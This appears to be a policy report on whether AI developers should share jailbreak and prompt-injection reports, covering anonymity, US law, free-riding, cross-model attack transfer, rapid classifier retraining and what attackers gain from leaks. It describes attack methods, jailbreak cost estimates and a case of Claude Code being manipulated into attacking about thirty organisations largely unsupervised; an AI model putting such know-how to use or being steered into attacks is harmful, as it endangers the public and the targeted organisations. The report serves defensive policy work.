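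The candidates are not always equally likely to be the source. DHS OIG found that a single company supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection of the US government's automated sharing programme in 2024. A reader who always guessed that company would have been right about nine times in ten, however many other companies could have sent the report. Even when k-anonymity hides which company sent a report, the report may still reveal that company's weakness. If only two candidates remain and both use the same filter, a reader learns that both may be vulnerable without knowing which one sent the report.

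A recipient with the exact prompt could also try to identify the sender by testing the prompt on competitors' chatbots. If it works on only two of them, the sender is probably one of the two, unless the sender fixed its model before sharing, in which case a chatbot that refuses the prompt looks suspicious. If the prompt works on all seven, the test rules nobody out. Attacks that work on many companies' models are therefore the easiest to report anonymously, and they are also the ones other companies most need to hear about.

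### Judging a report without knowing its source

Anonymity also makes reports harder for honest recipients to interpret. If two anonymous reports of the weather-forecast trick arrive in a week, the attackers may have targeted two companies, one company may have reported the same attack twice, or a second company may have repeated what it heard from the first. CISA's checklist asks whether the contributor obtained the information directly and how confident it is. An anonymised report can include the answers, but the recipient has to take them on trust. A standard format would make duplicates easier to spot, and *Position* (2024) proposes one based on interviews with experts.

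A report might also be deliberately false. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, expected groups that share security information to have the same problems with truth-telling as trade associations. They cite research showing that firms exchanging cost data have a reason to understate their costs, so that competitors leave them more of the market. An AI company could plant a fake jailbreak to waste its rivals' time or to make them train their classifiers to refuse harmless questions. If anyone can submit a report, a criminal could try the same.

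A company that receives an exact prompt can test it on its own model, which is a better check than most security reports allow. The test can confirm a jailbreak but can't disprove one, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. Addresses and accounts are harder to check, and a company that blocks them because of a false report may shut out real customers.

One remedy is a trusted intermediary that knows who sent each report but doesn't tell the recipients. It can ask the sender questions, combine duplicates and reject reports from impostors. MITRE receives incidents under a data-sharing agreement, keeps them in a protected database and can anonymise them before passing them on. CISA validates and anonymises what it receives, and in its automated programme it needs a contributor's consent to identify them to other federal bodies. The weakness is that the intermediary stores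 all the secrets in one place, which made the leaks from CERT possible.

Stable pseudonyms are another remedy. If every report from one company carries the label "Firm F", recipients can learn over time whether Firm F is reliable. But they can also combine clues from separate reports to identify the company. Suppose Firm F's first report fits companies A, B, C and D, its second fits C, D and E, and its third fits B and D. Only D fits all three, so the recipients now know who sent every report under that label. An intermediary can avoid this by keeping the track record to itself and attaching a grade to each report, such as "from a contributor whose earlier reports proved accurate".

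### What US law protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act") to encourage companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government. According to the federal agency CISA, companies may do so despite any other law if they meet the Act's requirements. Sharing with the government doesn't waive legal privilege, and regulators can't use the information for enforcement. The information is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which partly addresses the worry about giving a federal agency a description in confidence. The Act also protects companies from liability for information they send through the government's official sharing process.

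Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an exemption from antitrust law among the act's protections, which matters most when competitors share with one another. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) also lists protection from liability for monitoring networks, though not for operating defensive measures. These protections do not compensate a company for customers it loses after a leak.

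On 5 December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire six days later. Congress originally passed it for ten years, until 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown, was restored until 30 January 2026 and then lapsed again. On 3 February, President Trump signed a retroactive renewal to the end of September, and another stopgap then extended the protections to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

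A longer renewal depended on the annual defence bill. The House version would extend the Act through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). In the Senate, committee chairman Rand Paul insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step towards a government funding package that might include the defence bill, but senators were still negotiating it (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

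It is unclear how much a lapse would matter. The first one appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may have expected a retroactive renewal or relied on contracts. Business associations were more worried about Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. In a letter meant to persuade Congress to renew the Act, quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), they told House leaders that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without it.

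### Is a jailbreak a "cyber threat indicator"?

The Act covers AI-related information only if it counts as an indicator or a defensive measure. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, "a method of defeating a security control". A jailbreak is a method of defeating a safeguard, so a description of one seems to qualify.

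The difficulty lies in the definition of a security control, which must protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent may not qualify, because it protects the public. After a successful jailbreak, the attacker may have stolen no data and the chatbot may still work normally for everyone else.

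A company's lawyer could reply that the attacker damaged the system's integrity by making it do what its owner forbids. An opponent could point out that Congress excluded from "cybersecurity threat" any action that solely violates a consumer term of service, and that coaxing a forbidden answer out of a chatbot may be only such a violation. The exclusion would help the opponent less if the attacker had used a business account or a stolen one.

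Prompt injection fits the Act much better. If hidden instructions make an assistant send someone's private emails to a stranger, the attack plainly harms confidentiality. The definition also covers tricking a legitimate user into helping to defeat a security control. Distillation is harder to place because, although opening thousands of fraudulent accounts goes beyond breaking the terms of service, the attackers collect answers that the company sells to other customers.

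CISA's playbook leaves out AI safety, including risks to human life, health, property and the environment. The jailbreaks that most concern the Frontier Model Forum, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon, may therefore have the weakest claim to protection. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but that alone wouldn't settle whether they are protected, because the doubt is about what counts as a security control. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that the Forum's own legal arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how.

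### Why a company might take without giving

Even a company with complete legal protection and perfect anonymity has a reason not to share its own attack reports, since it can use other companies' reports without writing any, which economists call free-riding.

Gordon and colleagues model two firms that each want to minimise the cost of security plus the expected loss from a breach. Firm 1 spends $x_1$ on security and shares a fraction $\theta_1$ of what it learns, and firm 2 does the same with $x_2$ and $\theta_2$. In the simplest version, shared information directly replaces spending. If firm 1 would spend $x_1^*$ on its own, its best choice with sharing is

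$$x_1 = x_1^* - \theta_2 x_2$$

Suppose each firm would spend 100 alone. The formula then gives these results:

| Arrangement | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 100 | 100 |
| Both share half | 67 | 67 |
| Only firm 2 shares half | 50 | 100 |

When both share, each gets the same security as before for a third less money. But firm 1 saves even more if it stops sharing while firm 2 continues. Firm 2 then has to go back to spending 100, and because firm 1 benefits from half of that, it can cut its own spending to 50. Firm 2 has the same incentive to stop, and once both do, each spends 100 again. Gordon and colleagues prove that, without some additional incentive, sharing nothing is the only stable outcome. Sharing collapses in their model even though they deliberately left out any gain from a rival's misfortune.

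Sharing could also put the public at greater risk. In one of the model's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose. But if a jailbreak helped someone build a weapon, other people would bear most of the loss, and the company's saving would not compensate them.

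Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member firm for the others' losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then have a reason to prevent the others' breaches. But the organisers would have to verify every loss and know how likely each firm was to suffer one, which seems unrealistic for jailbreaks.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers and prices. Their two competing firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing carries a risk of leaks, but customers trust a firm more if its competitor shares information with it. The firm that receives the information can therefore charge more, which lets the firm that shared it raise its price too. In this model some sharing is profitable, and when one firm shares more, so does the other. Larger firms share more, as do firms with more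 similar products, but firms never share everything, because the cost of leaks eventually outweighs the benefit.

According to this model, large developers with similar chatbots are the kind of firms that should share. But the result depends on customers noticing and valuing the cooperation, and few people probably choose a chatbot because its maker exchanges jailbreaks with a rival. If sharing made customers less confident, the firms in the model would share nothing. The firms also gain partly by charging higher prices, which gives competition authorities a reason to be wary. Even so, Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms would choose to share less than is best for society.

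### The decline of automated indicator sharing

Since 2016, the US agency CISA has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a large voluntary programme that passes machine-readable indicators between companies and government bodies in real time. Taking part is free, the 2015 Act protects qualifying information, and contributors can withhold their identity from other federal bodies. If fear of lawsuits and embarrassment were the main obstacles to sharing, the programme should have done well.

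| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 report found that sharing fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. According to The Record, the report attributed the drop largely to a key federal agency that had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns. That agency had supplied about nine million records. The report also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The apparent recovery in 2024 came mainly from one security company that joined that March and passed on data from its own customers.

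This pattern partly fits Gordon and colleagues' account. Many organisations received indicators but a few supplied nearly all of them, as free-riding would predict. The loss of the federal agency doesn't fit, because a government body has no competitor to exploit.

Free-riding also can't easily explain why the number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024, since free-riders have good reason to stay in a programme that costs nothing. Many of those who left may have decided that the indicators weren't worth the effort of processing. The quality of the information had been a concern for years. DHS OIG (2020) recommended that participants share more to improve it, and DHS OIG (2022) still found limited progress. When inspectors later asked participants directly, only 10 of the 135 they contacted gave feedback. Those they interviewed found the programme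 useful, but they probably didn't include organisations that had already left.

The programme suggests that legal protection and anonymity are not enough for AI companies if the reports are poor. Anonymity can also make free-riding worse, because members can't see who contributes nothing. An intermediary that knows the senders could privately count each member's reports and remove members that never send any. MITRE has a milder version, which offers possible access in return for a submission. However, a company could qualify with one trivial report, and a form with few required fields makes that easy.

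## How much do defenders gain from a shared attack?

A company gains from a shared attack only if the attack also works on its own model and the company can turn a few examples into a defence that stops reworded versions. Researchers have tested whether both conditions hold. There is much less evidence on whether the company would soon have found the attack itself. If it would have, the warning adds little.

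### Does an attack on one model work on another?

The best evidence comes from a public prompt-injection competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants tried about 272,000 times to make AI agents do something harmful without the user noticing. Some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the other models.

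| Model the attacks had beaten | How often they worked on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (the most resistant) | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (among the most vulnerable) | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

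Attacks that beat a strong model usually work on weaker ones, but attacks that beat a weak model rarely work on stronger ones. An earlier Gray Swan competition, with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts, had the same result. This adds to the free-riding problem, because the company with the most useful reports has the least to gain from other companies' reports. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also found that models from the same developer tend to have the same weaknesses, so a company can learn a lot about a new model from attacks on its previous one.

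The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 rest on only 44 attacks. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. But some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so the measured rates would be below 100% even if attacks transferred perfectly. The models also date from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

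Chat jailbreaks transfer too, at somewhat lower rates. The most transferable attack in the *SoK* survey worked on other models about 43% of the time on average. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on one small open model and tried them unchanged on others, where they succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.9% on Google's small Gemma 3. These rates are for exact prompts, but a company that receives the technique can rewrite the prompt to suit its own model, so the technique may be relevant even when the original prompt fails.

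Whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another is partly predictable. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strongly the jailbreak works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. When they trained one model on another's answers to harmless questions, attacks transferred between the two more easily. A distilled model may therefore have many of the original's weaknesses, and reports about the original would be more useful to the distilled model's developer than to the developer of a model that works very differently.

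Each developer that partnered with Gray Swan received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models (those whose developers publish the files needed to run them). Only the government institutes received the full set, so a developer would not see attacks on a rival's closed model. Other developers therefore did not receive the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, which would probably have helped them most because they were the most likely to work on other developers' models.

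### From one example to a defence

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. They used six known strategies and three language models, each with a classifier that read incoming prompts. For each strategy, the defenders started with as few as one successful example. Another language model summarised how the example worked and wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful requests. The researchers built five defences from these attacks and a set of harmless prompts, then tested them on new attacks of the same kind and on versions altered in ways not found in that data.

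The best defence was to train the classifier further on the generated attacks. With one example of each attack strategy, this cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions. The classifier blocked only slightly more of the harmless prompts than before. The same training without the generated attacks left a success rate of about 12%, against 1.3% with them.

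Another defence used automatically written rules that matched text patterns. It did well on attacks of the same kind, but its performance fell much more on altered versions, which supports David C's warning against blocking known phrases.

Peng and colleagues' result is a good reason to think a company can gain from a single example. But they wrote the altered versions in advance, so no attacker probed the new classifier and adjusted. They also assumed the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and warned that a quick response is not enough if one dangerous answer can do serious harm.

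Later researchers tried to automate the updates. The system in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts that look unfamiliar and trains on them. It reached its best performance after a median of two rounds of training, though some complex attacks took up to 38.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, running such a system in a commercial safeguard classifier sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. When staff learn of a new jailbreak technique, they write a description and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then identify the pattern and apply it to harmful and harmless requests to produce about 4,000 training examples. The system drops many of the examples the classifier already handles well, retrains the classifier and checks that it hasn't become worse at stopping older attacks.

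A typical update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over after it failed twice on an attack in languages with little training data. The models that wrote the examples were weak in those languages. Ming and colleagues tested the classifier on three published attacks that they had reproduced separately. Its scores, which count both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 71–82 out of 100 to 92–97.

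A description and 30 examples are about what one company could send another through a sharing circle. Sangfor's staff already gather techniques from customers, their own tests, research papers and security forums, so a competitor's report could enter the same process and become a defence within a day or so. A person confirms each new threat before the system learns from it, which also offers some protection against the false reports discussed in the last section. The system currently handles only single requests or exchanges, so it would not help against a jailbreak spread over a long conversation.

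Ming and colleagues' comparison with AdaptiveGuard also suggests that outside reports matter most for attacks that a company's own detector misses. AdaptiveGuard scored only 18.8 out of 100 on one new kind of harmful misinformation, because the messages looked ordinary and its detector never flagged them. Without an outside report, a company that relies on its own detector can miss such a gap for a long time.

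### When the attacker changes the attack

The online game Tensor Trust provides evidence of how people use attacks they have seen. Players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account, and tried to trick the models guarding other accounts. Each player could read the full text of every attack on their own account. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from 2023 and 2024.

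After a successful attack, 27% of the victims returned to the game within a week, and 78% of those changed their defence. Attacks with similar wording succeeded against them 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards. The same attacks worked about as often against other players in both periods (25% and 26%), so attacks going out of date probably doesn't fully explain the victims' improvement.

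The improvement was smaller when the later attack differed more from the original. Chen and colleagues measured similarity by how many short strings of characters two texts had in common, and repeated the comparison with stricter and looser definitions.

| Later attacks included in the comparison | Fall in success against the victim, compared with other players |
|---|---|
| The same text only | 47.4 percentage points |
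| Very similar texts (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) | 37.8 points |
| Similar texts (0.6) | 24.5 points |
| Loosely similar texts (0.5) | 16.5 points |

Each estimate is based on 126 to 203 break-ins and on players who chose to change their defences. Most of these players were amateurs writing instructions for models that are now old, so a company with a trained classifier should do better. But the pattern suggests that a defender who learns from a single text may learn too little about the method behind it.

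*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows mathematically how much this matters. Suppose a model has $N$ weaknesses, and in each round its developer discovers one at random, which may be one it has already repaired. If each repair stops only the attack discovered, the expected number of rounds until the developer has repaired everything is

$$N\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

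If the attacks fall into $m$ families of equal size and each repair stops a whole family, the same formula applies with $m$ in place of $N$. With 100 attacks in ten families, the expected number of rounds falls from about 519 to about 29. A shared prompt is therefore much more useful to a company that can work out the technique and repair the whole family.

However, the model assumes that repairs work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) had AI agents take turns attacking and repairing conventional software. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker still won 115 of them. In one case the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. Someone attacking a chatbot usually can't read the updated classifier but can keep trying prompts. Peng and colleagues' 93.6% is therefore probably too optimistic against a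 determined attacker, and a shared attack may give the recipient extra time rather than lasting protection.

### Has public knowledge become defence?

Published jailbreaks are, in effect, attacks shared with everyone. If developers reliably turned this knowledge into defences, known techniques should no longer work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, allows a partial check. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried twelve attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions on eight open-weight systems. They excluded one attack because their automated judge couldn't assess the answers properly. MLCommons has not published the attacks.

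The researchers put 264 harmful requests to each system, first in plain form and then rewritten with the attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For requests about violent crime the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so the systems had learned to refuse plain requests much better than disguised ones. Role-play and template attacks worked best, with 35.7% unsafe answers. Earlier research had already shown that this kind of attack works, so public knowledge of it had clearly not led to a complete defence.

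The average doesn't show the difference between small and large systems. For the three smaller systems, the share of unsafe answers was about 21 percentage points higher under attack than with the plain requests. Among the five larger systems, it rose by only 3.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

Perhaps the developers of the larger systems had trained them on published attacks. Maple and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as a system not understanding the rewritten request or the judge not understanding the answer. A system may also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. That would use public knowledge for defence, but the system might then refuse harmless requests in the same style. The benchmark results can't distinguish between these explanations, and eight systems are too few to show that size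 has an effect.

The judge's errors add more doubt. On a sample that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers, even if all of them had been safe. It flagged 18.65%, so its error rates on the benchmark must have been different, and the true rates of unsafe answers could be higher or lower than those reported. We also can't treat the change from the previous version's 19.8-point rise under attack as progress, because MLCommons changed the systems, requests, attacks and judge.

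The benchmark also doesn't record when each developer learned of an attack or whether the developer responded. It left out closed models such as Claude, and MLCommons expects systems with additional guardrails to resist attacks better. The benchmark therefore can't show whether private sharing works better than publication. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, so their results probably owe little to its members' confidential exchanges. The results of the three smaller systems suggest that receiving information is not enough when a developer lacks the staff, computing power or incentive to train on it.

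### What threat feeds add in conventional security

Companies have exchanged and sold threat feeds, which are lists of suspicious internet addresses, domains and files, for much longer than they have shared jailbreaks. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li et al., 2019) compared a wide range of public and commercial feeds and found very little overlap. This could mean that each provider sees a different part of the problem, which would make pooling valuable. But the low overlap also means that a company can combine several feeds and still miss many threats, and Li and colleagues doubted that the feeds could do what their sellers promised.

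*Helping Hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) studied a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who collected information about online threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group's list of malicious domains came mostly from existing industry sources. Established detection systems had already flagged 58% of the domains when the group listed them, but only 25% of those related to the pandemic. The volunteers added most in the specialised area that had brought them together, although pandemic-related domains made up a small part of their list.

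The comparison with AI holds best for distillation, where companies also exchange accounts and addresses and each sees only part of a campaign. It is weaker for jailbreaks. A company can block a listed address without changing anything else, but it has to test a jailbreak on its own model and usually retrain a classifier. But a good description of a technique may stop hundreds of prompts, while an address becomes useless once the attacker switches to another. Bouwman and colleagues' finding probably applies to both distillation and jailbreaks. A group of AI companies that mostly exchanges jailbreaks already circulating on public forums would add little, no matter how many it exchanges.

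### Would well-staffed companies find the same attacks anyway?

The largest developers employ testers, pay outsiders to find weaknesses and have millions of real conversations to study. They also read the same papers and forums. If they all find the same attacks within days of each other, sharing saves only a few days, which may not justify the legal and commercial risks.

Gray Swan's competition provides some evidence against this. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of universal attacks, which worked on several models and in several scenarios with small changes to the wording. The largest group worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four of the groups, including the largest, each came from a single contestant, and the fifth came from nine. Although hundreds of people were competing for $40,000 in prizes, most of the widely useful templates apparently occurred to only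 one person each.

This evidence is incomplete. The researchers grouped attacks by similar wording, so two contestants who expressed the same idea in different words would have been put in separate groups. The competition was also short, and a company's team could have found the same templates a month later. Even so, the best attacks seem to depend on a few unusually skilled people, and no company employs all of them. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability, so a competitor with a similar weakness might not find it quickly.

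In the mathematical model of repairs, if six companies had the same weaknesses, discovered them independently and shared every discovery, each would learn of six attacks per round and finish its repairs in about a sixth of the time. If they always discovered the same attack in the same round, sharing would save no time. Real companies are somewhere in between. The Frontier Model Forum could help show where by publishing how many of the jailbreaks its members shared were new to the companies that received them.

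The objection that companies would find the same attacks anyway is much weaker for smaller developers. They have fewer testers, and attacks on stronger models are more likely to work on theirs. They are also mostly outside the Forum. If the largest companies would find the same attacks anyway, that is a reason to extend sharing to smaller companies, provided they can act on what they receive.

### How experts rank information sharing

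We have no direct measurements of the benefit, but expert opinion is some guide. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked specialists to rank ways of improving AI security, including protecting models from theft and controlling AI agents. "Advance information and incident sharing" ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

The researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68 at a workshop. Fourteen participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the effort it would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts with the same aim. They then calculated

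$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

Before averaging the importance scores, they converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the participants. This gives great weight to the highest scores. If four experts all score a project 4, its average is 10. If two score it 5 and two score it 3, its average is 50.5, although both sets of scores average 4 on the original scale.

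The headline ranking also combines three projects that the experts scored separately.

| Original project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence about threats with AI developers | 46.75 (second) | 0.14 |
| Better ways to share across industry and government, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 (seventh) | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 (seventh) |

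Government warnings therefore rank second for importance. The incident protocols moved up to sixth on the cost-effectiveness list when the researchers removed a higher-scoring project that was already on their importance list. Shared infrastructure is the project closest to companies warning each other about jailbreaks, and it scored much lower for cost-effectiveness than the leading project, a public collection of security guidance (2.29). This may be partly because the formula lowers a project's score for every existing effort, and several sharing schemes already existed.

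## How much do attackers gain when a method gets out?

Warning others about an attack method sometimes reveals it to attackers. They may read it in a publication, obtain it through a leak from a sharing group, or work it out from a fix or a vague description. They gain little if they already had a way past the safeguards or would soon have found one.

### What criminals and state hackers already use

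Many attackers lie about why they want a model's help. Google found in 2025 that hackers had obtained malicious code from its Gemini model by giving a false reason, according to Mynavi News' *AIを悪用するマルウェア登場、オンデマンドでコード生成* (2025). Google published some of the prompts, presumably because the trick was too obvious to be worth hiding. It also strengthened its safeguards, but noted that applying the change everywhere could block honest users.

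State-linked groups were still inventing false stories to get help from chatbots in May 2026, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). But Google's analysts judged that attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" against the core security of the leading models. Google was partly judging its own product, but the two findings are compatible. A false story can be enough to get a chatbot to look for flaws in a router, because an honest researcher might well ask for the same thing. It is much less likely to get help with a nerve agent.

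Attackers can still do serious harm by manipulating AI models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking roughly thirty organisations that September. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used no more techniques than many less dangerous attackers. It stood out because the software it had built around the model let Claude carry out most of the operation without supervision.

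Other attackers pay for a model that someone else has jailbroken. In February 2026 Google described Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. By November, underground shops were selling access to leading models and jailbroken ones for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Customers get the answers and may never see the jailbreak. The seller has good reason to keep it secret, because publication would attract rivals and prompt the AI company to fix the flaw. Publication could therefore hurt attackers who buy access.

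Some attackers post their methods. On 10 June 2026, a day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum claimed to have got round its restrictions on security topics. The user shared the jailbreak with a demonstration, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026). The user may have exaggerated, since people on such forums have reputations to build.

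Attackers don't have to defeat every model, because if one refuses, they can try another. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI increasingly caught people who appeared to be using several companies' models for one operation.

### How often do attackers succeed?

Threat reports are a poor guide to success rates because they describe the people a company caught. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and studied what people used Claude for rather than how many requests it refused. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting dangerous users.

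The same analysis is relevant to the first section's question of whether attackers are skilled enough to turn a description into an attack. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). If a model's help lets unskilled people do nearly as much damage as skilled ones, many more people could use a leaked jailbreak to do harm. However, Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and tools, so the measure is rough.

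Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none of it involved Fable or the equally powerful Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This suggests the safeguards deterred attackers, but Fable had been public only since June, and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic missed.

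Stolen access is more prominent in these cases than jailbreaks. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model. A stolen key makes the attacker's requests look like the owner's. It also makes searching for a jailbreak by trial and error less risky, since any ban falls on the owner's account.

A Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to extract keys from an AI vendor's test system, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating the approach with slight changes for each target. Anthropic says the attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it. A warning from the first victim could have helped the others, but only if it had reached them within a day or two.

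Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram is reportedly training members in jailbreaking so that they can repair weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. They add that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Both claims are second-hand, and they don't say whether the militants' jailbreaks worked or whether any attack depended on one. The Boko Haram report suggests that militants want jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence that they have useful ones. The claim about Russian criminals has more support, since the forum post is a first-hand example of at least an attempt.

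### What a jailbreak costs to find

Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break each of four leading models. FAR.AI's researchers divided known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote software to recombine them. They sent the models several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with chemical, biological, cyber and other attacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas.

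| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every area tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave estimate that the two weaker models have "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks. Some of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, and FAR.AI estimates that a person could find them in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. For these two models, publishing one more jailbreak of the same kind would have helped attackers very little.

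The gain is much larger when a model is well defended. Suppose an attacker tests combinations at random, each test costs $c$, and a fraction $p$ of the combinations work. The expected cost of finding a working one is

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

The following table uses invented numbers and assumes each test costs $1. The hint rules out nine tenths of the combinations, all of which would have failed.

| What the attacker learns | Weak safeguards (1 in 50 works) | Strong safeguards (1 in 20,000 works) |
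|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $20,000 |
| A hint | $5 | $2,000 |
| The working method | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The hint saves the attacker $45 in one case and $18,000 in the other. As safeguards improve, companies therefore have more reason to be careful about what they disclose, even in general terms. Attacks on a strong model also tend to work on weaker ones, but this adds less danger than it seems to, because attackers could already break those models cheaply.

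FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who already has its software, so they exclude the cost of building it. They aren't market prices, and the researchers deliberately held some attacks back. The figures are also based on little effort by the attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from each attempt could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

The figure of "more than $14,000" for the two strongest models also applies only to this way of searching. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that withstood FAR.AI's tests, so skilled people found what the software had missed. An amateur who obtained that method would gain far more than an intelligence service, which could hire such people and easily afford $14,000.

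A leaked method also lowers an attacker's risk of being detected. Every failed attempt on a company's own service gives the company another chance to notice the attacker, and somebody who receives a working method can skip most of those attempts. The dollar figures therefore understate how useful a leak is.

### When someone publishes the method

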